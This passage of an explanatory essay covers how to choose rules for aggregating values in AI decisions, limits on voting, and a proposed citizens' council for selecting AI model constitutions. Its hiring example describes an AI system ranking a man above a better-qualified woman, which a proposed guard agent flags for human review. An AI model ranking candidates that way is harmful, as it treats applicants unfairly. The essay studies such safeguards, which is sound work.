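Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, think that people rarely get stuck in the regress of choosing rules for choosing rules, because their opinions about rules follow coherent principles. Hardly anyone would insist on one kind of rule for decisions, a different kind for choosing that rule, and a third for choosing the second. People may also accept the same decision for different reasons. If two of three friends want one restaurant and the third prefers another, all three may accept the majority's choice, two because they like the restaurant and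 the third because she considers majority rule fair.

Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* proposes a method that avoids the second vote. Everyone names the procedure they consider right, and the group adopts the option that the largest number of these procedures would select. Suppose the clinical role names the weighted sum, the patient advocate names maximin and the institution names pairwise majority. The weighted sum selects A and the other two procedures select B, so the hospital adopts B, although no two roles agree on a rule. Dietrich acknowledges that this method is easy to manipulate, since people can name whichever procedure helps their favourite option. The group must also agree on which procedures are allowed.

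If people judge rules only by their results, votes on rules often lead back to the same option. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) reports that, in a large society choosing among three common rules, such votes can usually converge, with a small chance of deadlock. Suppose the hospital roles vote on whether to use plurality, Borda or pairwise majority. The clinical role votes for plurality, which would select A. If the other two roles both vote for Borda, Borda wins by 5 to 4 and selects B. But if they split between Borda and pairwise majority, plurality wins with 4 votes and selects A.

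With many evaluators, the data can also help select a rule. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) split the evaluators randomly into two groups and apply every candidate rule to both. They repeat this with other random splits and pick the rule whose two results differ least on average. This reduces the influence of chance in who happened to take part. The method makes little sense with only three roles, and a rule that consistently ignores a minority may do well on the test. Someone also has to decide which candidate rules are acceptable.

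### Practical ways to settle the rule

Even with this theory, someone has to make the first choice, but a hospital can make that choice harder to abuse. The simplest precaution is to fix the rule before the roles score the policies. Once everyone knows that the weighted sum selects A and maximin selects B, an argument about the rule becomes an argument about the policies. Requiring broad agreement for later changes to the rule also helps.

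Letting users choose the rule works best when only they bear the consequences. A user can reasonably tell a model how to weigh her own career against her free time. When a choice affects other people, the user is only one of the people affected, and a public body or a committee with members from each affected group has a better claim to choose the rule.

Whoever chooses the rule, a published record lets others check the decision. The hospital could publish the scores, the weights, the rule and the results under other common rules. Patients would then learn that B won under three rules and A under two, and could ask why the hospital chose a rule that favored B. But a record does little for people who cannot appeal, and publishing individual scores could expose the people who gave them to pressure.

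### Limits on what a vote can decide

Many people believe that some things should not be put to a vote. A *constraint* removes an option before the aggregation rule is applied, however many people support it. This is different from giving safety a large weight. If a weighted sum counts serious harm to one patient as a loss of 1,000 points, the gains outweigh that harm when 1,001 other patients each gain one point. A constraint against the harm rules out the option regardless of how many patients would gain.

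Constraints protect people who would lose every vote, and they can keep a majority from taking away a minority's say in future decisions. Ratto and colleagues' design includes such constraints.

The objection is that whoever sets the limits may already have decided most of the matter. Suppose that, out of every 10,000 patients, waiting would seriously harm 2 under policy A, 4 under B and 12 under C. A limit of 10 such cases excludes C but lets the roles choose between A and B. A limit of 3 leaves only A, so there is nothing to vote on. A limit of 1 excludes every policy, so the hospital needs a fallback. No medical fact determines which limit is right, even though a document could list any of the three under "patient safety".

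Even a limit that leaves several options can change the winner. Without C, for instance, B wins under plurality instead of A.

Without limits, the majority has power over everything, including other people's basic interests, so having none doesn't avoid the problem. A more modest answer is to keep the limits few and specific, state them publicly, and give people who disagree a way to challenge them. A two-tier constitution can protect the limits from an ordinary majority, but it also makes a badly drawn limit hard to correct, so the hospital should review its limits regularly.

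A constraint must also work when the system acts. Pesare and colleagues propose *guard agents* that check a plan before the system carries it out. In their hiring example, the system ranks a man above a woman whose experience fits the job better. A guard agent for gender bias flags the ranking for a human recruiter to review. Another agent decides which guards to activate for each task, so a right can go unprotected if that agent doesn't detect the risk. As with the peer-to-peer pattern, they illustrate this design with a scenario but have not tested it.

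### A citizens' council for model constitutions

The companies that develop widely used AI models set many of these limits. Some publish a *constitution*, a document that sets out the values and rules a model should follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) objects that these documents were shaped without formal democratic oversight and proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States.

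The Council would consist of 100 randomly selected people who together represent the country. They would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions from submissions by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check submissions for missing components and undue risks, and evaluate how models trained on each constitution behave. If AI capabilities outgrew a constitution, CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.

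Adopting one of the three constitutions would be voluntary, but the government would require it for federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to give up this lucrative business, and thinks large private customers would come to prefer the same standard.

The proposal answers the regress problem in a practical way, by giving one public body the authority to choose for a fixed period. It also separates that choice from the companies' commercial interests, at least in part. Frazier presents it as a sketch and concedes that it may have fatal flaws. Several objections follow from the problems above:

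- *Who sets the agenda.* The Council would select constitutions but not draft them, although later Councils could amend existing ones. AI companies can submit their own documents easily, while ordinary citizens need 100,000 signatures. Experts from government and industry would also compile the briefing material.
- *Who draws the limits.* CAISI would not select constitutions, but its judgment of what counts as an undue risk could remove options that many members want. A government that controlled CAISI could use this power for its own ends.
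- *Which voting rule the Council uses.* If every member has three votes, 51 members who vote together can select all three constitutions. Under a proportional rule, 34 members could secure one.
- *Who is missing.* In a purely random draw of 100 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population has no member about 37% of the time. Organisers can correct for this, but they have to decide which groups matter. People in other countries, who use the same models, would have no seats.
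- *Who makes the final choice.* A company could adopt whichever of the three constitutions constrained it least, so a weak third constitution could undo much of the effect of the other two.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. The Council could adopt a proportional voting rule before it sees the submissions, hear critics of CAISI's assessments, and require all three constitutions to share basic protections. A fair test would compare the Council with the present system and with a well-run panel of experts. It would also have to check whether models trained on the selected constitutions follow them, because voting on a constitution gives the public little control if it has little effect on the model.
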